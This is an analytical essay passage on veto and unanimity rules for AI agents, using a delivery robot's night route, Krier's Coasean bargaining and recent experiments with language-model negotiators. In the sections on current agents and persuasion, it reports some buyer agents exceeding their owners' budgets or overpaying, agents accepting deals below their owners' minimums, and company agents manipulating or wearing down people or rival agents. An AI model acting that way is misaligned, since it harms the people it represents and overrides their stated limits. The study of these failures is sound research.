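If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading the book beats the prude reading it, because the prude would rather not. The second man reading it beats nobody reading it, because he would like to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the second man. Each of the three outcomes therefore loses to another, so none is acceptable. Sen proved more generally that no rule can accept every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

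Suppose an AI agent has the only copy of the book and would otherwise leave it on the shelf. If either man can veto a loan for any reason, the prude stops the agent from lending the book to anyone. If each man controls only his own reading, the agent lends it to the second man, although both would have preferred the prude to take it. They could agree that the prude will read the book if the second man leaves it alone. But the prude would be tempted to stop after the first page, and the agent could only make sure he kept his promise by watching him read.

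The conflict is less serious for an agent under a veto than for a government that has to choose the best outcome. Since a veto only forbids actions, the agent can respect both men's spheres, though it will sometimes miss a deal they would both have liked. That seems a minor drawback if it means the agent can ignore the prude's opinion of what other people read.

### Who counts as affected

Limiting the permitted reasons for objecting also reduces the number of people who can object. If disapproval counts as an effect, anyone who hears about the night route can claim to be affected by it. Even if only losses in a person's own life count, it is hard to decide who is affected.

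Many democrats believe that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who takes part. He concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and that this would give almost everybody a say in almost everything.

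If the ten households refuse the night route, the robot never disturbs them, so on a strict reading they were never affected and had no right to refuse. If the company instead consults everyone the robot might disturb, it has to include the residents of every street the agent could choose.

Goodin was writing about voting, where each additional voter makes every other vote count for less. Adding a thousand people with little at stake may not change the result of a vote, but if each had a veto, any one of them could stop the action.

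Vetoes do have one advantage, which is that they apply to a specific proposal. Once the company has announced a route, it can compare each person's position with and without that route, which avoids the circularity Goodin described. But the company still chooses which route to announce.

A city could also set a minimum loss for a veto, so that a pedestrian who waits two seconds for the robot can't block it. But if 10,000 people each lost 0.5 from the route and the minimum was 1, nobody would have a veto, although the total loss of 5,000 would far exceed the company's gain of 75. An aggregate penalty would stop that route because it counts the total loss.

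Leaving people out can be dangerous if those who remain have views about them. Cederborg described an agreement between a fanatic who wants to punish the half of humanity he regards as heretics and an altruist who wants people's lives to go well on average. Suppose an AI could improve the lives of the other half by 10 each and worsen the heretics' lives by 5 each. The average would rise by 2.5, which satisfies the altruist, and the heretics would be punished, which satisfies the fanatic. If only these two count, the plan is a Pareto improvement.

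## AI negotiators as a way to reach unanimous consent

Asking everyone takes a lot of time and effort, partly because people have to read each proposal, work out what they would lose and then haggle. Some economists and AI researchers think software could soon do most of this work. Each household on the example street would have its own AI agent, which would know what the household objected to and could answer the delivery company within seconds. If reaching agreement became that easy, Buchanan and Tullock's main objection to unanimity would be much weaker.

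### The case for agents that haggle

Krier gives a detailed version of this argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining cost little. Bargaining is usually expensive because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce the deal. Krier thinks advanced AI agents could cut these *transaction costs* enough for private deals to replace many blanket rules.

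One of his examples resembles the night route. A family has a child with asthma, so its agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the residents' prices with the cost of another route, then pays or goes round. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to let her through. In another example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building must find the price at which every homeowner would accept the building, and builds only if the site is worth that much.

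The truck example works only if each price reflects the harm. Krier also wants the agent to be its owner's "tireless, personal advocate", and an advocate has reason to ask for more than the harm. In the example, a street's households lose an average of 50 in total, and the company gains 75. If every agent asked for over 50% more than its owner's loss, the total on a typical street would exceed the company's gain and the route would fail.

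Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to make it much cheaper to learn prices, negotiate terms and monitor compliance, but they leave open the net effect on welfare. An agent first has to learn what its owner wants, which the owner may be unable to explain or the agent may misunderstand. They think selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Noise is probably more like buying a house, since it matters which night it is, who is ill and whether the windows are open.

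Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion, as when AI-written job applications flood employers. Objections could multiply in the same way. At present, many people who would lose a little from an action never read the notice. An agent that reads every notice and can refuse effortlessly would object whenever its owner expected any uncompensated loss. A reader commenting on Krier's essay argues that some transaction costs are useful because the effort of overcoming them shows what people really want.

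Impatience also helps people reach agreement. Shahidi and colleagues point out that computing power limits an AI agent more than time does, so it can keep many negotiations going for much longer than a person could. By the same reasoning, a holdout's agent could easily keep waiting, and the last household to sign would be under less pressure to lower its demand.

Easier communication doesn't reveal private losses either. The impossibility result for large groups assumes that bargaining takes no time, effort or money, so it applies to AI negotiators too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that reduce demand for one another's products by replacing workers with machines. It argues that even if many firms could negotiate that easily, each would still have a reason to automate.

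### One price for ten households

Krier expects some residents to name absurd prices, and his first remedy is a voluntary bargaining club. Each household privately enters the lowest payment it would accept. The software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the deal goes through, every household receives the same clearing price. No household can demand more as the last signer, because nobody signs after the others. Krier also claims that each household does best by entering its true figure, since an inflated one could block the deal and wouldn't raise the payout.

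He doesn't explain how the software would find the clearing price. If all ten households must be willing to accept it, it has to be at least as high as the highest figure entered. Writing mᵢ for household i's minimum, the price is

p = max mᵢ

and the company pays 10p. It can afford this only if p is no more than 7.5. With the same spread of losses as before and honest reports, the chance of that is about 6 per cent, no better than when the company itself offered every household 7.5. The highest of ten losses averages about 9.1, so the club would typically ask for 91 for a route that earns 75 and does 50 of harm.

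Krier's claim about honesty fails for whichever household sets the price. Suppose nine households enter 6 or less and the tenth would lose 7. If the tenth honestly enters 7, the price is 7 and that household gains nothing. If it enters 7.5, it gains 0.5 and the company still breaks even. A household that loses only 2 could also enter 7.5 and gain 5.5 instead of 5. Because everyone knows what the company earns in this example, every household with a loss below 7.5 does best to enter 7.5. The route runs just as rarely as before, but the company only breaks even. If the company's earnings were secret, some households would guess too high and even fewer deals would succeed.

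Some auctions remove sellers' incentive to exaggerate their minimum price by letting a rejected bid set the payment, so that no one who sells can affect what they receive. This doesn't work for a purchase that needs all ten households to consent, because there is no rejected bid. A price fixed in advance would keep the households honest, but the purchase would succeed no more often. Paying each household its own stated minimum would reward exaggeration again.

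Krier also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and demanding a single sum from a polluting factory. This could give poor neighbourhoods bargaining power they lack today. But the residents would still have to divide the money, and those who claimed to suffer most would want the largest shares. They would then face the same problem of unverifiable losses among themselves.

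### Charging for a high price or a refusal

Krier's second remedy is a charge based on a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. People periodically pay a percentage of the value they claim, so a household that overstates its loss pays more.

Suppose that each night a company arrives whose top price for one household's consent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The household has declared a value D. It pays a charge of τ × D every night, and must sell its consent for D to any company willing to pay that much. If its true loss is L, it can expect

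(D − L) × (1 − D/10) − τ × D

which is highest when D = 5 + L/2 − 5τ. The table gives the best declaration for three households.

| True loss | No charge | Charge of 10% | Charge of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 7 |

Honesty is a household's best strategy only if the rate equals the chance that a company would buy at the honest price. No single rate works for everyone, because that chance is 10 per cent for a loss of 9 and 90 per cent for a loss of 1. At a rate of 50 per cent, the sound sleeper still overstates the loss, while the light sleeper, who loses 9, declares only 7. On about a third of nights, she has to sell for 2 less than her loss. She also pays 3.5 every night, whether or not anyone comes, whereas a veto without the scheme would have kept her street quiet for free.

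This assumes that she can afford the charge. Suppose she starts work at four in the morning and can spare only 0.5 a night. At a rate of 10 per cent, she can declare at most 5. A company that would have paid 7.5 gets her consent for 5, which leaves her 4 worse off, or 4.5 with the charge. A richer neighbour who would lose only 1 can declare 10, pay 1 a night and keep the route away. In general, a person who can spend B a night can't protect a loss larger than B/τ, because the charge on a declared loss is the same whether the loss is real or a bluff.

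Krier suggests public support, including a basic allowance of computing credits, so that poor people have good agents. But the woman in the example needs money to back her declaration, and a better negotiator wouldn't supply it. Krier does recognise the related problem that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now.

His third remedy is to make any coalition that vetoes a project reimburse others for the loss the veto causes. Suppose the night route would cost nine households 5 each and the tenth 10, and the company pays nobody. If the tenth refuses, the company loses 75 and the other nine are spared 45, so everyone else loses 30 on net. The tenth household would have to pay 30 to avoid a loss of 10, so it lets the robot through. It would refuse only if it stood to lose more than 30, which is exactly when the total harm to the households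 would exceed the company's gain of 75.

If the figures are accurate, reimbursement leads to the right decision and gives the tenth household no reason to exaggerate. But the household loses 10 and receives nothing, so it effectively no longer has a veto. The company now has the right to make noise, and the household can only pay it to be quiet. The idea is more appealing in Krier's case, where homeowners who block new buildings raise other people's rents. Even there, someone has to calculate the loss, and whoever expects to be reimbursed has a reason to exaggerate it.

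Krier calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional matter that agents can't settle, and he would leave it to existing law and democratic politics. He would also limit bargaining. Communities would decide some questions, including neighbourhood character, by equal votes instead of payments, although his example of the ugly building uses a price. The state would forbid actions that create catastrophic risks, such as making a pandemic pathogen, because nobody could put a fair price on them.

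### Enforcing what the agents agree

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding some of the technology such a system would need. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal securely with one another. The programme includes a physical test site, due to open in early 2027, where agents will run small businesses while rival teams earn rewards for finding their weaknesses. ARIA also funds software tools and basic research. The programme's thesis (ARIA, 2026) uses Krier's delivery vehicle example to illustrate deals too small to negotiate today. ARIA lists collusion between agents and unequal access among its concerns.

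Cryptography and secure hardware could help the bargaining club by keeping each household's minimum secret from the company, proving that the software had followed its rules and releasing the payments automatically. But they can't show that a household that entered 7.5 would really lose that much.

In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro describes a project in which two language-model agents negotiated a contract and turned it into a program that enforced the terms. He says the next goal is 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, so even a contract for the ten households would go beyond what his team has shown.

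### How well current agents negotiate

Agents usually reach a deal when only two sides have to agree. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew the likely demand for the product. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain before counting delay. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 closed 98.0 per cent of deals as a buyer and 95.6 per cent as a seller in tests where a profitable deal was possible.

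Even at those rates, unanimous consent would be hard to get from a large group. If a company had to close a separate deal with each household, and each deal independently had a 98.9 per cent chance, it would get all ten about 90 per cent of the time but all hundred only 33 per cent of the time. Tactics that work against one opponent may also fail when many households have to agree. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost before making concessions. If ten agents opened this way for households losing 5 each, they would ask for 150 in total, twice what the route earns.

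Liang and Xu's agents were also slower than ideal bargainers, taking 2.98 rounds on average compared with 1.25. Under the paper's assumptions about how much is lost by waiting, this used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gain.

A high rate of agreement can also mean that negotiators are accepting bad deals. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. The researchers deliberately left out safeguards such as human approval and automatic profit checks, which a real company would probably use.

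Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found a similar problem in games where a company proposed a project and negotiated with a ministry, local communities and advocacy groups. Each of the five parties had a private minimum, and a deal needed four votes. In the baseline games, GPT-5.4-Mini without its reasoning mode reached agreement 99.5 per cent of the time, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own minimum, was 67.8 per cent. With reasoning switched on, the figures fell to 95.5 and 14.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better, with 94.5 per cent agreement and 0.5 per cent invalid. If a household's agent accepts less than the household's minimum, the household loses the protection of its veto without knowing it.

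Sarker and colleagues also gave one party a secret wish to prevent any deal. The other agents could identify the saboteur within a few games, but they reached agreement more often only when the researchers told them explicitly how to use what they had learned, which raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points. The four-vote rule let the others go ahead without the saboteur. Under unanimity, the saboteur could have blocked every deal even after all the others had identified it.

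*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared unanimity with majority rule. Three copies of a model each represented a group, one of them chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. With GPT-4.1 in games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited every group.

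In 60 further games with a Qwen model, the group that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if they reached no agreement. The second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second group vetoed. Proposers made an offer that would help everyone in only 6 of the 60 games. When Ali showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about what choosing at random would produce. The voters accepted every offer that would help everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed every offer that would hurt it.

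All the payoffs in Ali's games were public, so private losses and misreporting can't explain the failures. The representatives used their vetoes well, but the one that controlled the agenda asked for too much. On the example street, the company's agent would control the agenda. A count of the households each option would leave better off might improve its offers, although Ali tested this on only one model, with four plans and no payments between groups.

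Differences between agents also affect who gains. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. Stronger models got better prices, and the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points against the weakest seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by as much as 14.9 points against the weakest buyer. Some buyers also exceeded their owners' budgets or paid more than the retail price. Those models are now old, but newer ones still differ. Liang and Xu found that when a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 70 per cent of the gain on average with Alibaba's models and 40 per cent with OpenAI's.

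*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also reports that language-model agents cooperate poorly when their positions are unequal, as they would be on a street with both light and heavy sleepers.

The best evidence with real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without consulting them again. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, some people were represented by Opus 4.5 and others by Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The median price was $12, and for the same item Opus earned $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

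The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers trading spare belongings with colleagues, and a seller who gets $38 for an unwanted bike may still be better off. The experiment therefore shows people gaining unequally, which a veto doesn't prevent, rather than agreeing to be harmed. But it also shows that a household's satisfaction is weak evidence that its agent bargained well.

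### Consent won by persuasion

The company's agent could also win consent by changing what people believe. Suppose it convinces a light sleeper that she will lose 3 when she will actually lose 9, and pays her 4. She consents, but the route leaves her 5 worse off, so the condition Vᵢ(a) ≥ Vᵢ(b) is false for her. Persuasion can also correct a mistake. If she feared a loss of 9 and the true figure was 3, playing her an accurate recording of the motor would help both sides.

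Whether her agreement counts depends partly on what the veto is for. If it is meant to protect her wellbeing, her consent is only evidence that the route won't harm her, and that evidence gets weaker as the company's agent gets better at persuading people. If agreement is itself the justification, as it was for Buchanan, she can validly accept a bad deal, but presumably not if the company lied to her or threatened her.

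Manipulation is harder to classify. An agent might try a thousand messages on similar people and choose the one that works best on tired parents, even if that message contains no false statements. One possible test is whether a parent would still agree if she knew how the agent had chosen its words. Another is whether she could refuse and be left alone. If the agent asks every night and she has a 5 per cent chance of giving in each time, there is a 79 per cent chance that she will agree within 30 nights. A company can wear people down this way if it keeps asking after each refusal but treats any agreement as final. A refusal should therefore stand for a fixed period unless the offer changes.

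If each household has its own agent, the company may try to persuade that agent instead. ARIA lists persuasion among the ways an outsider could get an agent to bargain away its owner's goals. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) notes that studies from 2024 and 2025 found models about as persuasive as people. It used 1,049 games to separate the influence of the agent that asks from that of the agent that holds what it wants, and found that the second agent had more influence on the outcome. It also cites an earlier contest in which every model was better at resisting persuasion than at persuading. If this holds for neighbours' agents, choosing a good agent for each household would protect people more than policing the company's language. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents provided by a platform may steer users towards the platform's interests, so the households shouldn't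 rely on negotiators supplied by the delivery company.

When an agent agrees to something, its owner has at most consented to the instructions it follows, and those instructions can lack detail. Anthropic's interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The blog Knowledge Problem adds that people discover their preferences by seeing results, so instructions given before the first night run may be wrong by the second.

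A household could let its AI negotiator refuse offers alone but require the household to confirm, after a day's delay, before the negotiator accepts a serious loss. A mistaken refusal would usually lose the household a payment, while a mistaken acceptance could mean months of lost sleep. With one route and ten households, each household would need a few minutes to confirm. If an agent makes hundreds of decisions an hour, these confirmations would bring back the human effort that the negotiators were supposed to save.

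## Limited vetoes and other weaker rules

AI negotiators would keep the unanimity rule and try to make agreement easier to reach. A city or a developer could instead weaken the rule by ignoring a few objections, limiting how much each person can block, letting the company act if it pays for the harm, or letting an objection delay an action but not stop it. Each change removes some of the veto's faults but leaves somebody with less protection.

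### Ninety-five consents out of a hundred

The simplest change is a threshold, as in Wicksell's approximate unanimity. Suppose a hundred households vote on an action that would harm nobody, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting by mistake. If the rule ignores up to m objections, the action passes with probability

Σ C(100, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to m

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to pick j households out of a hundred.

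| Consents required | Harmless action passes | Households the group can override |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 0 |
| 99 | 73.6% | 1 |
| 98 | 92.1% | 2 |
| 95 | 99.9% | 5 |

Most of the improvement comes from ignoring the first two objections. If the approval of 95 of the 100 households is enough, any five can lose their sleep or their homes and have no power to prevent it. They should not have to rely on a neighbour objecting by mistake, although if all five object and the other 95 make mistakes at the same rate, a sixth objection would block the action 62 per cent of the time.

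A threshold also weakens holdouts, because the company does not need any particular household's consent. It helps much less when households' losses are private. Suppose each of the hundred households again has a loss between 0 and 10 that only it knows, and the company offers them its entire gain, 7.5 per household. About 75 will accept, so the route will almost never get 95 consents. A threshold of 70 would let it pass about 90 per cent of the time, but then around 25 households would receive less than they lose.

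The count also leaves out who objects and how strongly. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group's consent should follow from its members' views, and its examples include guardrails on autonomous systems. It proves that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the alternatives, treat people equally, treat equivalent options equally and never reject an option because it gained approval. But a threshold can't distinguish five scattered people with mild objections from five neighbours on one corner who all consider the plan close to the worst possible.

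### Juries and a third button

Some people object because they have seen something that worries them, though they don't know whether the action would be harmful. A unanimity rule can work badly with such evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues this about juries. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can reason that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have presumably seen evidence of guilt, so she may vote to convict despite her doubts. The paper shows that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the risk of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury.

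The same reasoning applies to three households considering a new route. Suppose the route is equally likely to be good or bad for all of them, and accepting a bad route is as harmful as rejecting a good one. Each household has one clue, which is right two thirds of the time. If the other two consent only when their clues are good, a household with a bad clue should consent too, because two good clues outweigh one bad one. But if the other two always consent, it learns nothing from their consent and should refuse. The only stable pattern between these extremes is for households with bad clues to consent about 32 per cent of the time. The group then makes the correct choice 65 per cent of the time. If the households followed the majority of their clues, they would be correct 74 per cent of the time.

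Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose a ballot with three options: yes, no and veto. The action goes ahead if

number of vetoes = 0 and number of yes votes ≥ k

where k is usually a simple majority. In the street example, households with good clues vote yes, those with bad clues vote no, and nobody needs the veto. The group therefore reaches the 74 per cent that its clues allow. Bouton and colleagues describe the same example by saying that unanimity leads to the right decision about 88 per cent of the time and their ballot always does. Their 88 per cent matches the ratio of 65 to 74, so it seems to measure success relative to the best possible use of the clues.

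In their proof, Bouton and colleagues separate people who would lose from the action whatever the facts from people who share an interest in getting the facts right. Anyone sure to lose will block the action under either rule. Everyone else's votes therefore matter only if no such person is present, so they can vote as if that were true. The three-way ballot then lets a household report bad news without vetoing the action. They prove that nobody, even after learning their own interests and clue, is worse off under this ballot than under ordinary unanimity. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (2014), the earlier working paper, adds that the ballot protects even the smallest minority as well as unanimity does and pools information at least as well as a majority vote.

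The ballot does not always do better than unanimity. If everyone expects the "no" button to go unused, people may behave just as they would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this unlikely because the pattern collapses once a few people vote no. The two rules also give the same results when one bad clue is strong enough to outweigh everyone else's good ones. No single value of k is best for every kind of decision.

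### Testing the ballot with coloured balls

The same three economists tested the ballot on students in Bonn in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016). A computer secretly chose a blue or a red jar and showed each student in a group of nine one ball from it. The group earned more if it named the right jar. Red counted as the status quo, so any student with a veto could impose it. In one setting, 70 per cent of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. In the other, 1 per cent of the balls in the blue jar and 30 per cent in the red jar were red, so one red ball was stronger evidence than eight blue ones. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the second half of the rounds.

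| Voting rule | Both colours equally informative | One red ball is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Yes, no or veto, relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |

The three-way ballot did well in both settings, whereas unanimity and majority rule each did badly in one. The difference between the ballot and unanimity in the second setting was not statistically significant. Under unanimity in the first setting, students with a red ball refused 47 per cent of the time, twice as often as the theory predicts, so groups missed many good opportunities.

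The relabelled ballot in the last row followed the same rules, but its buttons said "blue", "abstain" and "red", and "red" was the veto. In the first setting, 28 per cent of students with a red ball vetoed, compared with 2 per cent when the veto had its own button. A delivery company using this ballot should make "no" an ordinary vote against and put the veto on a separate, clearly marked button.

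A separate veto button should also reduce mistaken vetoes. In the first setting, students with a blue ball vetoed 0.5 per cent of the time under the three-way ballot and 7.8 per cent under unanimity. If students acted independently, nine students who all held blue balls would block the right decision about 4 per cent of the time under the three-way ballot and 52 per cent under unanimity. Even at the lower veto rate, a hundred people would wrongly block the decision about 39 per cent of the time.

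All the students wanted the same thing, so these experiments tested how well the ballot pools information, not how well it protects someone with a private loss. The students also couldn't talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) argues that when a model includes deliberation or mistrials, under some conditions jurors vote honestly and unanimity does better than any alternative. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many people did vote to convict against their own evidence under unanimity, but the groups' decisions differed from what the theory predicted. Neighbours can talk before they vote, so the third button may help them less than it helped the students. It would help most where people have little time or hide what they know.

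The UN Security Council uses a similar rule, although only its five permanent members have vetoes. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and a permanent member with reservations can abstain without blocking it. According to a count that Bouton and colleagues cite, at least one permanent member did not explicitly support 300 of the 1,068 resolutions adopted from 1946 to 1997. If abstentions had counted as vetoes, those resolutions would have failed unless the abstainers had voted yes instead.

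The three-way ballot doesn't stop holdouts. In the model, nobody can pay anybody else, so nobody vetoes to get money. On the night route, though, a household that wants a higher payment or has taken a competitor's bribe could veto, just as it could refuse under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues suggest a version in which the action needs a majority and fails only if more than f people veto it. With f = 1, no household could block the action alone, whether it was holding out for money or facing a real loss. They only conjecture that this version keeps the ballot's advantages.

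### One veto each

In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a way to give everyone a veto without letting anyone block everything. Under *voting by veto*, each member of a group makes one proposal, and the status quo is added to the list. The members then each strike out one option, in random order. With n members there are n + 1 options, so exactly one remains.

Suppose three households would each lose 5 from a night route, and the company offers 21 for them to divide. The table shows each household's gain or loss under the three proposals and with no route.

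| Option | First household | Second household | Third household |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposes 14, 3.5 and 3.5 | +9 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Second proposes 7, 7 and 7 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Third proposes 3, 4 and 14 | −2 | −1 | +9 |
| No route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal division survives whatever order the households go in, whether each strikes out the option it likes least or plans ahead. The first and third households gain nothing by asking for so much, because somebody strikes out their proposals. A household also can't hold out for more money by threatening to stop the route, since it has only one veto and the others can use theirs differently.

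Everyone also gets to put an option on the list, which an ordinary veto doesn't allow. This could have helped in Ali's language-model games, where the representative that stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone but relied on another representative to put it to a vote. Ali didn't test a rule that automatically put such a plan to a vote.

One veto protects a person from only one bad option. Suppose the first household proposes a noisy charging point under the third household's window, and the second proposes one beside the third household's door. The third household can veto only one of these. If the others veto its own proposal and the option of no route, it ends up with a charging point by its window or its door.

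Hervé Moulin, another economist, extended the idea to groups. Under his *proportional veto*, a group that agrees on which options are worst can exclude a share of the options that matches its share of the population. As Dong and colleagues explain, Moulin showed that this is the most blocking power a rule can give without sometimes excluding every option. It therefore prevents the deadlock that Gregg and Jeff's vetoes would cause.

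Dong and colleagues adapt the rule to consent. In their version, a group S can block an option c if none of its members approves of c and

share of options that every member of S prefers to c > 1 − |S|/n

where |S| is the number of people in the group and n is the total number. Suppose ten households consider twenty delivery schedules and dislike all of them to some degree. For one household to block a schedule, more than 90 per cent of the list has to be better, so it can exclude only its worst. Two households with the same worst three can exclude all three, and five can exclude their worst nine. The approval condition is Dong and colleagues' addition. They give an example in which almost everyone approves of almost every option, yet Moulin's original rule selects only one that nobody approves of.

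The protection depends on who writes the list. A company could remove one of the twenty schedules that few people mind and add a decoy it has no intention of running, in which the robot plays music at three in the morning. A household that ranks the decoy last uses up its blocking power on it and can no longer block the schedule that was its worst before, which may be the one the company wants. An independent body would have to remove such decoys.

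*k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of rules in which a number k sets how much protection minorities get. In the example of the ten households and twenty schedules, its formula lets one household exclude its worst schedule when k is 20, but requires three households to agree when k is 5. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies a similar adjustable balance between majority power and minority protection. It also lists uses of Moulin's rule in choosing sites for wind farms, managing spent nuclear fuel, and federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners.

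Researchers have begun to use the proportional veto in AI alignment. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose a statement that people with different views can accept. An AI system can write practically unlimited statements, so nobody can rank them all. The paper's algorithm samples statements and voters, and returns a statement that very probably satisfies an approximate version of the rule. Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this with fewer queries, and they tested theirs on synthetic preferences. Dong and colleagues tested their own rules on five datasets, including evaluations of AI ethics, and found that rules lacking minority protection in theory also failed to provide it in the data.

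*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists minority protection as unsolved for models trained on many people's values. One concern is that protecting each group by giving it a separate version of the model makes that group easier to manipulate. The rule is also hard to apply to a delivery robot, because somebody has to list the possible actions and give the households time to rank them before the robot moves.

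### Paying for harm without asking

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways to protect a right. Under a *property rule*, nobody can take the right unless its owner agrees to a price. Under a *liability rule*, somebody can take it without the owner's agreement but must pay an amount that a court or another public body sets. A veto over the night route is a property rule if households can accept payment to waive it. A liability rule would let the company run the route but require it to pay the households for lost sleep.

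New York's highest court made a similar choice in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* in 1970. Neighbours had sued over dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant. The court let the plant keep operating if it paid them for the permanent harm, so the neighbours could not force it to close.

This removes the holdout problem, since no household can refuse. It also works on a long street where each household's loss is known only to itself. If an official sets the payment at the average loss of 5 and there are a hundred households, the company pays 500, keeps 250 and runs the route. Under the four assumptions of the earlier impossibility result, no voluntary procedure could have approved that route more than 0.002 per cent of the time.

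The payment doesn't fully compensate people with unusually large losses. A light sleeper who loses 9 receives 5, ends up 4 worse off and has no right to refuse. The official could ask for each household's actual loss, but then everybody would again have a reason to exaggerate. Setting the payment too low also encourages harmful actions. At a payment of 2, the company would profit from a route that earned it 3 per household but did each household 5 of harm. Krier's charge on declared values is partly a liability rule, because a household names its own price but can't turn away anyone who pays it.

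Disputes over the payment can use up much of what the rule saves, as they did with the forced sales in Winn and McCarter's land experiment. Paying the people harmed is also difficult if they don't know which agent caused the harm or if its owner has gone bankrupt.

Calabresi and Melamed described a third kind of protection, *inalienability*, under which the law forbids some transfers even between willing parties. A city could use it to ban certain agent actions outright, so that a company couldn't buy a poor household's consent to a serious risk of fire.

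### Stopping first and reviewing afterwards

An objection could also pause an action until somebody has looked into it. Staff in many dangerous workplaces have this power, called stop-work authority. US rules for offshore oil and gas, for example, require operators to let anyone on site stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work resumes once the person in charge of the facility decides the danger has passed.

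A mistaken objection then only delays the action. Under individual vetoes, mistaken objections would usually stop an agent from finishing the earlier job of twenty harmless actions. If each objection instead leads to an hour's review, the agent will lose about two hours on average and then finish.

Holdouts also have less power. Suppose a review takes two nights, and each lost night costs the company 4. The company would then pay a household at most 8 to withdraw an objection that the reviewer would reject. But if the household can object again as soon as the review ends, it can keep the route closed indefinitely. The rules would therefore have to require new evidence for a second stop.

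People who have the authority to stop work don't always use it. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster cited a survey of workers on the rig, taken a few weeks before the explosion. About 46 per cent of the crew surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey measured fear of reporting, not how often anyone stopped work. Even a count of stops would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that a site was safe or that its workers were afraid.

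Neighbours don't depend on the delivery company for their wages, so they may object more readily than an oil worker would. But they usually know less about the machine. A temporary stop still leaves them at risk if the harm happens before anyone can object, or if the reviewer works for the company and wants the robot moving again.

### A night route with a small harm and a grave one

Suppose one of the ten households would lose 3 from the night route, and the other nine would lose nothing. In a second version, the robot's charger could overload the street's old wiring and cut power to a ventilator that keeps one resident alive. In both versions, the other nine households consent and the company again gains 75.

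| Rule | One household loses 3 | One resident could die |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten must consent | Route runs, and the household gets nothing | Route runs |
| Yes, no or veto | One veto stops the route | One veto stops the route |
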